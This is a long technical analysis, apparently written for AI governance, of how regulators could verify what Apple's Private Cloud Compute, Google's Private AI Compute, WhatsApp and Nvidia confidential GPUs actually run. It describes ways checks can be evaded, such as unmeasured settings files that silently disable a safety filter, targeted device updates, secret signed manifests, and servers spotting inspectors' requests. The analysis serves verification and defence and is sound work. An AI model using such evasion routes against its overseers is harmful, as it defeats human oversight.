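Neither Apple's launch post nor its June 2026 announcement explains how a phone learns that Apple has withdrawn a release. One way Apple can withdraw a release is to stop signing the boot tickets and trust caches that servers need to run it. This requires no change on the phones, but a server already running the release could continue until its next restart, and outsiders would have to trust that Apple had stopped signing.

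Approvals that expire would be better for a governance log. If each approval lasted seven days, verifiers would reject a flawed release within a week of its last renewal, even if the server never restarted. But whoever signs the renewals could shut the service down by withholding them, so a treaty would have to specify when that is allowed.

Each early withdrawal should be a new entry in the log, so the operator cannot quietly reverse it. The verifier then needs a recent copy of the log, because a rollback to an older copy could otherwise hide the withdrawal.

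### Keeping attackers from choosing their victim

A server can pass every check and still be unsafe, because a listed release may contain a flaw or an attacker may have tampered with the hardware. Apple also uses a defence it calls target diffusion, which makes it hard to send a chosen person's requests to such a server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes the goal of this defence, non-targetability, as an interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before, and notes that it also reduces the damage from hardware that leaks data.

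If PCC had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for ten chosen at random, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1 percent of requests. Apple's real numbers may be quite different. To read one journalist's requests, the attacker would need to get that server onto the journalist's lists, but the load balancer cannot identify which lists are the journalist's.

An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put the bad server on every list instead of 1 percent of them. Apple says the selection is statistically auditable, so an audit could reveal this kind of bias.

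After 100 requests from the journalist, there would still be a 63 percent chance that the bad server could open at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The attacker would not know whose request it was unless the text revealed it, as the text of an email often does. Target diffusion therefore protects people much better from being singled out than from an attacker who collects whatever arrives and searches it for names.

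The defence also fails if the attacker can identify the journalist's traffic another way. For example, the relay company could pass internet addresses to Apple, or the attacker might use timing. NCC Group reported that timing could in theory unmask users of Google's Private AI Compute. Google replied that the large number of users makes matching queries to people difficult.

Encryption keys can also identify people. Under the relay protocol, Oblivious HTTP, a phone encrypts its traffic with the gateway's public key before sending it to the relay. If the operator gave the journalist a different key from everyone else, it could identify the journalist's messages by the key that decrypted them, even though the relay had hidden the address. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system allowed this attack, although the protocol's standard requires a defence against it. Apple defends against it by publishing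 the gateway's keys in its transparency log, so that everyone can see which keys are in use.

The same danger applies to the keys that sign tokens, since a token signed with a key made for one person would identify that person despite the blind signature. The IETF's document on Privacy Pass, the token system that Apple's resembles, lists consistency of issuance among its privacy considerations. PCC servers have different keys, but each server must give every phone the same one.

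### Servers that check other servers

Some requests need more than one server. The contents list of the revised PCC Security Guide, as ConductAtlas captured it, describes an agent that runs on a "proxy" server and calls tools on others. PCC servers check one another's attestations on the phone's behalf, so the phone does not check every server itself. Apple calls this transitive trust.

The phone confirms that the proxy is running a listed release, which contains code that refuses servers without valid attestations. If the code works, the phone can rely on the second server without seeing its evidence, and the second server can check a third in the same way. Google also relies on transitive trust in Private AI Compute, where a front-end server checks other servers before passing requests to them.

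A flaw in the first server's checking code affects every server behind it. An attacker who took over a proxy could forward the user's data to a machine that no phone would have accepted. Inspectors therefore need to examine the servers' checking code as closely as the phone's. A governance scheme could also require each server to pass the evidence it collects back to the verifier, which could then identify every machine that took part.

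Agents also make it harder to keep the promise of stateless computation, which in 2024 meant keeping user data only until the server had answered. The revised guide describes a Multi-Turn Agent that holds conversations over a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state", meaning the servers keep some information between requests. Apple says its requirements are exactly the same. That can be true if a "request" now means a whole conversation, but that is a weaker promise than deleting the data after each answer.

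Keeping a conversation on one server may not expose more data overall than having the phone resend the whole conversation at every turn. If each of 20 turns went to one of 1,000 servers at random, a particular bad server would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing at least one turn, along with everything said before it. If the conversation stayed on one server, the chance would be 0.1 percent, though the bad server would then see all of it. The larger drawback is that the data stays on the server longer, and inspectors have to confirm that the server deletes it when the connection ends or fails. A promise of "bounded" state is hard to test without a published limit on how much the server keeps and for how long.

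An agent may also do some of its work outside PCC. For example, Siri may need a web search to answer a question about current events, and Apple explains how searches are handled in a separate privacy document. The phone's check of PCC servers doesn't verify how a search service treats the data it receives.

### The record on the user's device

Users can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report in the privacy settings of an iPhone, iPad or Mac and export a file of the requests that the device has sent to PCC. According to Apple's instructions for Mac, the report can cover the last 15 minutes, which is the default, or the last seven days. It includes requests from an Apple Watch and requests to outside AI services that the user has connected. It may omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

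Few people seem to have learned much from the Apple Intelligence data protection report at first. heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* cites a survey by the news site 9to5Mac in which only 15 percent of respondents found anything in their reports. Even heavy use of the writing tools often left the report empty. The tests by Dittmar and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation, since several of those tools never contacted PCC.

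A more basic limitation of the report, for a suspicious user, is that the device that checks the servers also writes the report. Faulty or malicious device software could accept a bad server and leave that server out of the report.

### Apple writes both sides of the check

Apple writes the server software, the program on the phone that checks it, and the updates to both. It could release an iOS update that lets phones accept servers running unlisted software. Apple also controls the hardware keys behind the attestations, which is why Trail of Bits thought in 2024 that attestation gave users only limited guarantees. *OpenPcc* makes a similar criticism and proposes that the party running a service should never be the one that vouches for it.

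The best reply is that outsiders can examine the phone's software too. Apple has released the source code of privatecloudcomputed and of CloudAttestation, the component that validates attestations, under a limited-use licence. Researchers can also study the program as it runs, as Dittmar and colleagues did on a Mac with some of its protections turned off and on an iPhone that Apple provides for security research. If Apple weakened the check for everyone, the change would be on a very large number of devices, where any competent researcher might find it.

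This is a real deterrent, but it is weaker than the server-side protection. Researchers cannot rebuild Apple's programs from the source code, so they cannot easily confirm that phones run the published code. Nothing blocks a phone whose checking program is missing from a public log. The phone installs updates signed by Apple.

An update for one person would be harder to catch than an update for everyone. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI by creating special software for a single iPhone that a dead gunman had used. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. PCC's anonymous tokens and relay would not prevent a targeted update like this, because it would change the victim's phone, not a server. If phones refused any update missing from a public log of device software, a targeted update would be much harder to hide.

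A regulator or treaty partner can avoid much of this problem by writing its own checking program and running it on its own machines. The PCC Security Guide has an appendix on what an attestation contains and how to validate it, which is the kind of documentation an independent programmer would need. To deceive such a verifier, an AI company would have to falsify the evidence, because it could not change the checking program.

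## Opening the software to outside inspection, and what inspectors have found

A regulator's verification software can confirm that a server is running a listed release, but people still have to inspect the release, and Apple gives them plenty to examine.

### What Apple gives inspectors

Apple mostly publishes binaries, which are programs in the form a processor runs. They are slow to read because compiling removes the comments and most of the names that programmers use to explain their work. Apple also removes the symbols, which are labels that would help a researcher tell one function from another.

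Apple has released the source code of the two programs behind the phone's check and of splunkloggingd, which filters the logs that may leave a server. All three are under the same limited-use licence. Researchers can also read source code for parts of the software that start a server and handle its requests.

The Virtual Research Environment lets researchers watch the software run. It needs a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple adapted the startup process and the kernel, the core of the operating system, to run in a virtual machine, but the programs above the kernel run as they do on a real server. The environment also includes a simulated Secure Enclave, which Apple had never before opened to researchers in this way. A researcher can start any release, send it requests, attach a debugger and change the code. For example, to test the promise that servers keep nothing,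 a researcher could send a request containing an invented word, then search the virtual machine's memory and disk for that word after the answer arrives.

Unlike a production server, this copy answers with demonstration models instead of the ones Apple's customers use, runs on simulated hardware, and lets the researcher choose its settings.

Apple pays for reports of serious flaws in Private Cloud Compute, with maximum rewards ranging from $50,000 to $1 million depending on the type of flaw. It offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that exposes someone's request data, up to $150,000 for one that also needs a privileged position on the network, and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover. In 2024 Apple described these rewards as comparable to those for iPhone flaws. They were the same in October 2026, but by then Apple was offering $2 million, before bonuses,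 for the worst attacks on its devices, which gives researchers some reason to work on the iPhone instead.

Apple also commissions conventional audits, such as Ernst & Young's examination of how Apple provisions PCC servers, published with *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (Apple, 2026).

### Testing the live service

Dittmar and colleagues, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Technical University of Darmstadt, went beyond Apple's research tools and tested the production service. They presented the results at WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, in June 2026. They asked whether Apple's devices follow the published protocol, whether any undocumented configuration affects privacy, and whether outsiders could use PCC for their own purposes. They also asked how PCC's model compares with Apple's claims about it, and whether Apple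 had trained the model itself.

Dittmar and colleagues did most of their analysis on an M4 Mac mini running macOS 15.5, then confirmed that an iPhone 16 with iOS 26.2 used the same implementation. They reverse-engineered the device's programs, monitored the messages between them, and varied what the device sent to see how the live service would react. They sent more than 40,000 requests in total.

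Apple's devices follow the published protocol, with some deviations in how they handle tokens. The Privacy Pass standard calls for a random number in each token. Apple instead derives the number in its one-time tokens from the long-lived token, so anyone with all the necessary data could link requests to one another. Only the server that processes a request receives all of that data, which limits the risk, but Apple's defences against targeting are supposed to withstand a compromised server.

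The live service was also less strict than its documentation describes. It did not check that the two kinds of token belonged together, and it did not strictly enforce the single-use limit on one-time tokens. Servers also appeared to skip a signature check on the long-lived token, though the published source code includes it.

None of this exposed the text of anyone's requests, and nobody could use the service without a valid one-time token. The missing checks would mainly protect Apple against abuse of the service, and the team warns that skipping the signature check could undermine abuse controls that Apple may add later. The team reported everything to Apple before publishing. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

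Apple reserves direct access to PCC for its own software, so the researchers built a chat program and used it to ask the model thousands of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With five worked examples before each question, the method Apple used in 2024, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published figures. When the researchers let it reason step by step, its score fell between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. The gap might come from a different version of the test, different settings, or Apple having benchmarked a slightly different model. The researchers suspected several causes at once but could not separate them.

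A regulator who tried to check the same-model claim by asking the model questions would run into the problem that a test score can change for many reasons, whereas the hash of a set of weights changes only if the weights do. Questions are still an easy way to look for signs of a change. The team repeated selected requests between December 2025 and early March 2026, got the same results, and concluded that the model had not changed, even though Google and Apple had announced a new one in January. Such a check would probably detect that the whole model had been replaced, but it could easily miss a change that affects only rare requests.

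The evidence that Apple trained its own model is weaker. Dittmar and colleagues gave four models 31 variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one life to save several, and the models disagreed on 14 of them. The researchers took this and other differences in the answers as a sign that Apple had trained its own model. But further training or different instructions can make the same underlying model answer moral questions differently.

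The researchers also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is what one would expect if the servers keep no data, but a server could also store every request and never use it in an answer. An inspector has to examine the software to rule that out.

### When the source code and the server disagree

Apple may have turned the signature check off with a setting, compiled the production software without it, or published source code from a different version. The attestation would have been valid in each case because it identifies the binary, not the source code. Anyone who had read only the source would have wrongly concluded that the servers were checking the signature.

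A reproducible build would remove some of this doubt. If compiling the published source always gave the same binary, an inspector could compile it, calculate the measurement, and compare the result with the log. A match would show that the logged software was built from the published source.

Ordinary builds of the same source code rarely produce identical files. If the compiler writes the time into the binary, compiling the same code a few minutes later produces a different hash. Folder names, the order in which the compiler reads files, and small differences between tool versions have the same effect. Developers fix this by setting a standard date, sorting the files, and publishing the exact version of every tool and library. They also have to exclude the maker's digital signature from the comparison, since nobody else can produce it.

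Reproducible builds take a lot of work but are clearly practical. Tor Browser, a web browser designed for anonymity, has had them for years, and so has much of the Debian version of Linux. Outsiders can't reproduce PCC's builds, partly because Apple has published only some of the source code.

A governance scheme could use reproducible builds without making the source public. Three laboratories, each chosen by a different party and bound to secrecy, could receive the source, build it separately and sign the resulting measurement. The verifier would accept a release only if all three signed measurements matched the log. The laboratories should not all rely on one compiler supplied by the company, because a backdoored compiler could insert the same malicious code into all three builds.

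Even then, the laboratories could not determine from a matching build which settings Apple uses. The source and the binary could match even if Apple had used a setting to turn off the signature check.

### A flaw in the startup software

One flaw in PCC's server software has become public since Apple opened the system to researchers in 2024. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found it and received a $150,000 bounty, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). No other PCC bounty seems to be public, though researchers do not always announce their rewards.

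When a PCC server starts, a program called darwin-init downloads and unpacks software packages. It did not properly check the file names inside a package, so a malicious package could put files wherever its creator chose, even outside its own folder. Selmanaj found the flaw using the Virtual Research Environment. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two safeguards that might have stopped the attack, but the function for validating the packages' configuration was empty in the published source, and the hash check on each package was optional. An empty function is much easier to notice in source code than in a binary, which is a good argument for releasing even part of the source.

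Selmanaj used the flaw to plant a settings file for the server's logging program, which then sent its logs to a machine he controlled. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists the contents of those logs, including which app made a request, the approximate length of the prompt, and how long the answer took. Apple's source code reportedly marks some of this as information that should not appear in public logs.

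The attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The record, dated 18 May 2026, shows no known exploitation and lists release 5E290.3 as the fix and every earlier release as affected. Such records often use that range by default, but if it is accurate, the flaw was open to discovery for up to 19 months after Apple released its research tools.

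### Settings that change what a program does

In Selmanaj's attack, the logging program worked as designed and sent its logs to the destination specified in the settings file, so the attack did not have to alter any of Apple's approved programs.

A safety filter could be defeated the same way. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks any request that scores above a threshold, which it reads from a file. If the operator changes the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the filter blocks nothing, but a measurement of its code stays the same because the code has not changed.

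PCC's attestation covered the approved software and its packages, but Selmanaj found that it did not cover files on the server's writable data volume that could affect how programs behaved. According to Cyber Security News, an altered server could therefore look identical to a clean one when a device checked it. Selmanaj tested this only in the research environment, so nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a production server. MITRE describes Apple's fix as improved validation of file paths. That blocks this way of planting files, but would not by itself make the attestation cover those files on the data volume.

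Other companies have had similar problems. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing and found that servers read certain settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider could have used those settings to load malicious code without affecting the attestation, and Meta has since added checks to prevent this. NCC Group raised a related concern about Google's Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) says it was unclear whether some programs relied on configuration packages that Google's log did not track, and recommends that the log include them.

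The safest approach is to include the settings in the measurement, so that the operator has to log every change. This would be awkward for settings that change every hour, such as how many requests a server may handle at once, but the measured code can impose limits on those. If the safety filter rejected any threshold above 0.6, an inspector could test it at 0.6 and know that no permitted setting was more lenient. A governance scheme should probably measure every setting that affects a governance claim and use limits only where measurement is impractical. Inspectors would also need a complete list of the files and network sources that each program takes instructions from.

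### How Google and WhatsApp compare

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, including 15 person-days on the public summary. They did not examine the processors' confidential computing platform or the phone apps.

In November 2025 Google was publishing the hashes of its server programs, but not the programs. Auditors had to work inside Google's systems, so in practice only Google and the people it admitted could verify the servers. Google planned to let experts inspect attestation evidence, make more of the code and binaries available, and extend its bounty programme to the service.

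NCC Group reported 11 findings, three of medium risk and the rest low or informational. It judged that Google had robustly limited the danger of exposing user data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. Users worried about a rogue employee should find this fairly reassuring, but it would be much less useful to a regulator, who has to consider that the company's leadership may be breaking the rules.

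WhatsApp's Private Processing handles AI tasks such as summarising unread messages. When Meta announced it in April 2025, it promised to publish the server images and the source code of some components, and to have a third party keep the log. A third-party log improves on both Apple's and Google's arrangements.

| System | What outsiders get | Who runs the log | Can outsiders reproduce the builds? | What auditors or researchers found |
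|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Server binaries, some source code, research tools | Apple | No | Lenient token checks; a flaw in the startup software, now fixed |
| Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Hashes of the server binaries, source code for some components | Google | No, they lack the full source and the binaries | 11 findings, none above medium risk; some settings possibly missing from the log |
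| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Server images and some source code, under Meta's 2025 plan | A third party | Not the whole system, since Meta promised only part of the source | Attestations that an attacker could reuse, unmeasured settings, and encryption keys that could single out a user |

As the table shows, none of the three companies offers everything a regulator would want. Apple's research tools, a log kept by an outside party and reproducible builds would together make a stronger combination than any of the three companies has now. The findings do not show which system is safest, because the auditors had different assignments and a longer list of flaws may only mean that the auditors looked harder.

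### What to ask of an inspection programme

A governance body could roughly estimate its staffing needs from NCC Group's 100 person-days. If a first examination takes that long and each monthly update takes another ten days, the first year requires 220 person-days, or about one full-time inspector for each company. That is probably too low, since NCC Group examined only selected components and had Google's cooperation. Its consultants also found the code complex and hard to navigate, and needed Google to explain its internal systems, so inspectors would do better to stay with one company for several years than to start afresh with each contract.

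Bounties can add to this work, but someone has to review the reports they attract. According to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026), Apple limited the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue. The limit affected serious researchers too. *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (TechSpot, 2026) recounts a complaint from a firm called Bynario that the new policy had held up its reports of dozens of vulnerabilities. A governance body that invites reports from the public will need people to sort them, and should probably require a working demonstration before an expert reviews a report.

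It should also pay for discoveries other than exploitable flaws. A regulator would want to know that a company had run an unevaluated model or turned off a required filter, even if the software had no bugs. An employee may be better placed than a security researcher to notice this, so employees should be eligible for the rewards and have legal protection.

According to Apple's bounty rules, PCC's server software has no beta releases, so the public cannot test a version before Apple puts it into service. A governance scheme could reasonably start by giving inspectors 30 days with each release other than an emergency patch, provided that they also receive the source code and a list of changes. Reading the changes is much quicker than rereading everything. The startup flaw suggests that inspectors could still miss problems with more time, so the body should be able to reopen any approval when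 new evidence appears.

Companies and inspectors will often disagree about publication. Apple does not pay researchers who disclose a flaw before it has released a fix, and it decides which reports qualify. The payment rule gives Apple time to protect its users, and Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. But if a fix takes a year, a researcher who needs the money has a strong reason to stay silent. NCC Group gave its detailed reports to Google privately and published a summary. Dittmar and colleagues could publicly describe the missing checks even though Apple had decided not to change them.

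Official inspectors should have at least that much freedom. They could send their full findings to the regulator and the company on the same day, and publish them after 90 days or once a fix is in place, whichever comes first. The company could ask for more time or for trade secrets to be removed, but someone else would decide. A treaty would also need a rule for cases where publishing a flaw would help attackers steal a model's weights.

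Access to live servers is the hardest kind to negotiate, and the evidence from PCC suggests that it matters a great deal. The research environment was enough to find the startup flaw, but researchers found the lenient token checks only by testing the production service. NCC Group's consultants lacked permission to look for themselves, so they had to watch over a shared screen while Google crashed its own programs to show that the programs did not save users' data.

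Apple has promised selected researchers access to live PCC servers in Google's data centres in a "research mode". This would let them examine real hardware, which they cannot do with the virtual machine. But a server in research mode may not behave exactly like one in production. Inspectors should therefore be able to choose machines at random from those in service, record their measurements and settings before the switch to research mode, and then confirm that only what the mode requires has changed.

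Inspectors should also send ordinary requests without identifying themselves. PCC's privacy design would help, because a server that cannot tell who sent a request cannot easily behave better for an inspector. The requests would have to look ordinary in number as well as content. Dittmar and colleagues repeatedly ran into Apple's limits on heavy use, and any exemption from such limits would let the company identify which requests came from inspectors. A governance body would therefore need many devices and accounts, each sending no more requests than a normal customer would.

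## Getting the same evidence from Nvidia GPUs

Apple doesn't sell its PCC servers, and *OpenPcc* concludes that other companies cannot adopt the system because it depends on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem. Most AI companies run Nvidia GPUs alongside Intel or AMD processors, so a governance scheme has to collect its evidence from those chips.

On such a server, the evidence comes from at least two chips. The GPU can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia part running approved firmware in a protected mode, and the processor can prove which software controls the GPU. Evidence from the GPU alone would not show a regulator which AI program the server was running.

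### How a GPU proves what it is

Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. In this mode the GPU shields its memory from the rest of the server and encrypts its traffic with the processor. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how a verifier checks a Hopper GPU:

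1. Each GPU contains a device identity key. Every time it starts, it also generates an attestation key from measurements of its startup state, and signs the public half with the device identity key.
2. The verifier sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The GPU writes its measurements and the random number into a report and signs the report with the attestation key.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key to the device identity key and on to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
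5. The verifier reads the firmware versions in the report and downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for those versions, which Nvidia has signed.
6. The verifier compares each measurement in the report with the reference.

The random number shows that the report is recent. Each measurement in the report is compared with the expected value for the same position. In a simplified example, a report holds five measurements. Nvidia's file for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, gives the expected values for positions 1 to 3, and its file for the driver gives those for positions 4 and 5. If the operator has installed an altered VBIOS, the measurement at position 2 might differ from the expected value, in which case the check fails.

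Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verification software returns. They include whether the GPU's measurements match, whether it started in secure boot, which is meant to admit only signed firmware, and whether its debugging facilities are on. A verifier should reject a GPU in debug mode even if every measurement matches, because debugging tools are designed to expose what a chip is doing. The document gives only Ampere and Hopper as valid architectures. Blackwell GPUs also support attestation, so the document is probably out of date, but anyone writing a verifier should test it on the exact hardware it will check.

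According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the revocation check covers both stolen device keys and the certificates behind the reference measurements, so Nvidia can withdraw its approval of firmware that turns out to be flawed. This procedure is better documented than Apple's, since Apple has not explained publicly how its phones learn that a release is no longer acceptable. The revocation service's answer can include its own random number, which stops an operator from replaying an old "good" answer. If Nvidia has only suspended a certificate, the software issues a warning, and the verifier's policy determines whether to accept the GPU in the meantime.

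### Reference measurements without a public log

Nvidia calls a file of expected values a Reference Integrity Manifest. It creates these files when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and hosts them in a central repository. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, the values describe the hardware configuration, firmware, the state of the hardware during and after startup, the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed data whose format Nvidia does not publish. None of these values identifies an AI model or the program that runs it.

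The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows a single command that lists the name of every manifest in the repository, including those for network cards and the switches that connect GPUs. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows how to download a manifest manually with a key from a standalone developer account.

Nvidia signs the manifests, but its documentation does not mention an append-only log. The signature proves that a manifest came from Nvidia, but not that everyone received the same manifest or that Nvidia has kept every manifest it issued on the public list. Someone who used coercion or bribery to get a manifest for spying firmware signed could show it only to chosen verifiers. Those verifiers would find a valid signature and matching measurements, and nobody else would know that the manifest existed. PCC's log is designed to make such secret exceptions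 visible.

A governance body could close much of the gap without Nvidia's help. It could download the full list of manifests every day, record a hash of each one in a log with independent witnesses, and instruct its verifiers to reject any manifest missing from that log. Verifiers would then reject a secret manifest until it was made public.

Relying on Nvidia's services has a second drawback. A verifier can run the comparison on its own machine, but it still needs Nvidia's manifests and certificate status, according to Intel's documentation for its own attestation service. If Nvidia's revocation service went offline, the verifier would have to stop accepting GPUs or rely on old answers. Nvidia also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, according to its privacy notice. A treaty partner checking a secret facility might object to an American company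 receiving that information, which is a separate concern from who controls Nvidia's signing keys. Inspectors could reduce the problem by downloading certificates and manifests in advance, but they would then learn about revocations later.

### Where the AI program comes in

Nvidia's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, the program on the processor through which the operating system controls the GPU. An engineer discovered this by accident and described it in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The engineer had altered the driver, and the GPU still passed every check. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements refer to firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

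The driver handles the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. An altered driver could copy those keys, and the GPU's report would still look normal. Evidence about both the driver and the AI program therefore has to come from the CPU.

Intel's version of that evidence is part of Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which runs a whole operating system inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual ones, cannot read it. According to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), one register holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial configuration and firmware. Four more record what happens afterwards, typically firmware settings, the operating system, the startup options, and events after startup.

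Software can add to these four registers but not overwrite them. Each addition replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together:

new value = H(old value, new measurement)

If a server loads a spying program and then an approved one, the approved program cannot erase the record of the first, because the final register value depends on both programs and their order. When a verifier asks for evidence, Intel's software puts the register values and the verifier's random number into a report. A separate protected program signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.

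This evidence covers the AI program only if someone sets up the system to include it. One common method uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a disk against a single hash. If that hash is in the startup options, which the processor measures, the measurement also covers every file on the disk, including the driver, the AI program and possibly the model's weights. If the program downloads its model after startup, the measurement is the same whichever model it downloads.

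| Component | What outsiders can obtain | Which evidence covers it |
|---|---|---|
| AI program and model weights | Whatever the operator publishes | The processor's, if the measured disk includes them |
| Nvidia's kernel driver | Source code | The processor's |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Signed binaries | The GPU's |
| VBIOS | Signed binaries | The GPU's |
| GPU's protected mode and debug setting | Nvidia's documentation | The GPU's |

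The verifier also needs to know that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work. An operator with one unaltered GPU and one altered GPU might forward the unaltered GPU's report but send the work to the other. Software inside the virtual machine usually prevents this by checking the report and agreeing encryption keys with the GPU that signed it. The altered GPU cannot read the work without those keys. A remote verifier can rely on this check because the processor's evidence identifies the software that performs it. PCC servers use the same transitive trust among themselves.

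The scheme also depends on both Intel's and Nvidia's attestation being sound, so the second vendor adds another way for it to fail. An attacker who can forge Intel's evidence can fake the software that vets the GPU, and one who can forge Nvidia's can get genuine software to accept a bad GPU.

The encryption between the processor and the GPU also detects tampering, so it matters even to a regulator that only wants proof of what a server runs and has no users' secrets to protect. Without it, an operator who controlled the connection could replace an evaluated model's weights after the processor had measured them and before they reached the GPU.

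The security firm CENSUS tested the combined arrangement on Google Cloud, with TDX and H100 GPUs, and reported the results in *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*. It confirmed that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but found weaknesses it thought Google's customers would need addressed. This is reasonable evidence that the parts work together on commercial servers.

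Even a complete set of valid measurements may not rule out access by an administrator. According to Schambach and colleagues, many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line with full privileges inside a running confidential virtual machine. The attestation does not change when they do this, although the hardware still keeps the cloud provider out. Their remedy is a kernel module, itself part of the measured system, that hashes the AI program while it runs. A separate service releases the decryption keys only if that hash is on an approved list. They also turn off the features that copy a program's memory. In their tests, this added no measurable delay on top of ordinary confidential computing. Apple's PCC servers have no remote command line at all, which is probably easier to inspect under a governance scheme.

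### Signed firmware and open drivers

Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, so an inspector can read it, compile it and include it in a measured disk. The source code of the basic verification software is also public. CUDA, the larger body of software that AI programs use to run on the GPU, is mostly closed, but a measurement can still identify which version a server has.

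The firmware is the hardest part for an inspector to check, because Nvidia distributes it as signed binaries without source code. Among other things, it runs the GPU System Processor, a small controller on the GPU that receives every command from the driver. A back door there could expose or alter the GPU's work while all the measurements still matched Nvidia's reference values, because those values would describe the firmware with the back door included.

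Apple also withholds most of its source code, but it gives researchers readable boot firmware, tools and rewards. Researchers can also reverse-engineer Nvidia's binaries, but Nvidia gives them less help. The GPU therefore gives a verifier proof that Nvidia approved the firmware. This protects well against a dishonest operator, but not against Nvidia's own mistakes or any function it has hidden in the firmware.

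Several laboratories could build Nvidia's firmware confidentially, as they could an AI company's server software. There are far fewer firmware versions than AI programs, and each inspection would serve every data centre that used that version. Nvidia would also agree to this more readily than to publication, though a rival state might not accept laboratories in the United States.

### What ordinary cloud customers can verify

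Many AI companies rent their servers, which also run the cloud provider's software. Eisoldt and colleagues examined five confidential computing services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in early 2025. They found that customers of all five had to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker, although the marketing of such services implies that trusting the chip maker is enough.

On Google's TDX service, the processor correctly measured the virtual machine's firmware. But the firmware was closed-source, so customers could not reproduce the measurement and could only compare it with a value from Google. The same firmware recorded the later measurements, including the operating system's, so those depended on Google too.

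Amazon had published its firmware, and customers could reproduce the measurement. However, the measurement covered only the firmware, not the operating system, and Amazon altered customers' disk images with a closed tool before starting them.

On one of its two services, Microsoft placed its own closed layer between the customer's system and the hardware. This layer requested the hardware's report once, at startup, and stored it, so the customer could not insert a fresh random number. The optional checking service also came from Microsoft, and customers could confirm its integrity only against a value Microsoft supplied.

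Eisoldt and colleagues call these services, strictly speaking, superfluous for anyone who needs to exclude the provider. That seems too harsh for a customer worried about a rogue technician or another customer on the same machine, since the hardware still blocks many attacks of that kind. But their strict reading is right for a regulator, because a cloud provider that also develops AI would be supplying the firmware that measures its own compliance.

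They suggest legal, technical and commercial causes. Governments can compel providers to hand over data, technical obstacles or a lack of resources may prevent customers from supplying their own firmware, and some customers only want protection from one another. Providers may therefore have to keep supplying the firmware. But Amazon's example shows that they can publish it, and a regulator with enough leverage could require them to.

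The review covered processors, not GPUs, and services have changed since. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of one Google service could have Intel check the evidence instead of Google. The checker is then separate from the provider, but the firmware remains closed, so Intel would still need someone to tell it which measurement to expect.

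### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Apple had that kind of leverage with Google. Apple's June 2026 expansion combines parts that any large customer can rent with arrangements that ordinary customers don't get. Nvidia confirmed that the GPUs are Blackwell models running in confidential mode. Intel's TDX protects the virtual machines. Google's Titan, a small security chip on the server, checks the machine as it starts up (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple still runs other requests on its own chips.

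Apple departs most from common practice in how it treats the host, meaning the hypervisor and other software outside the protected virtual machine. Confidential computing normally assumes the host is hostile and leaves it out of the evidence, because encryption is supposed to make its behaviour irrelevant. But a hostile host can sometimes work out secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. Like most work in the field, the analyses by Schambach and colleagues and by Eisoldt and colleagues exclude these side-channel attacks. Apple includes them, so it must publish all the software from the firmware through the host to the AI application, and nobody may have privileged access to any of it. An attacker would then have to run spying software on a host that proves which software it is running.

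This explains why Apple and Google built an open-source host stack. A measurement of the host would mean little if outsiders could only compare it with a number from Google. The firmware that Eisoldt and colleagues criticised has a similar limitation. Google's use of open designs for its security chips should also help. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan, a public design for a root of trust, among the projects behind Titan, although that does not make the finished chip open.

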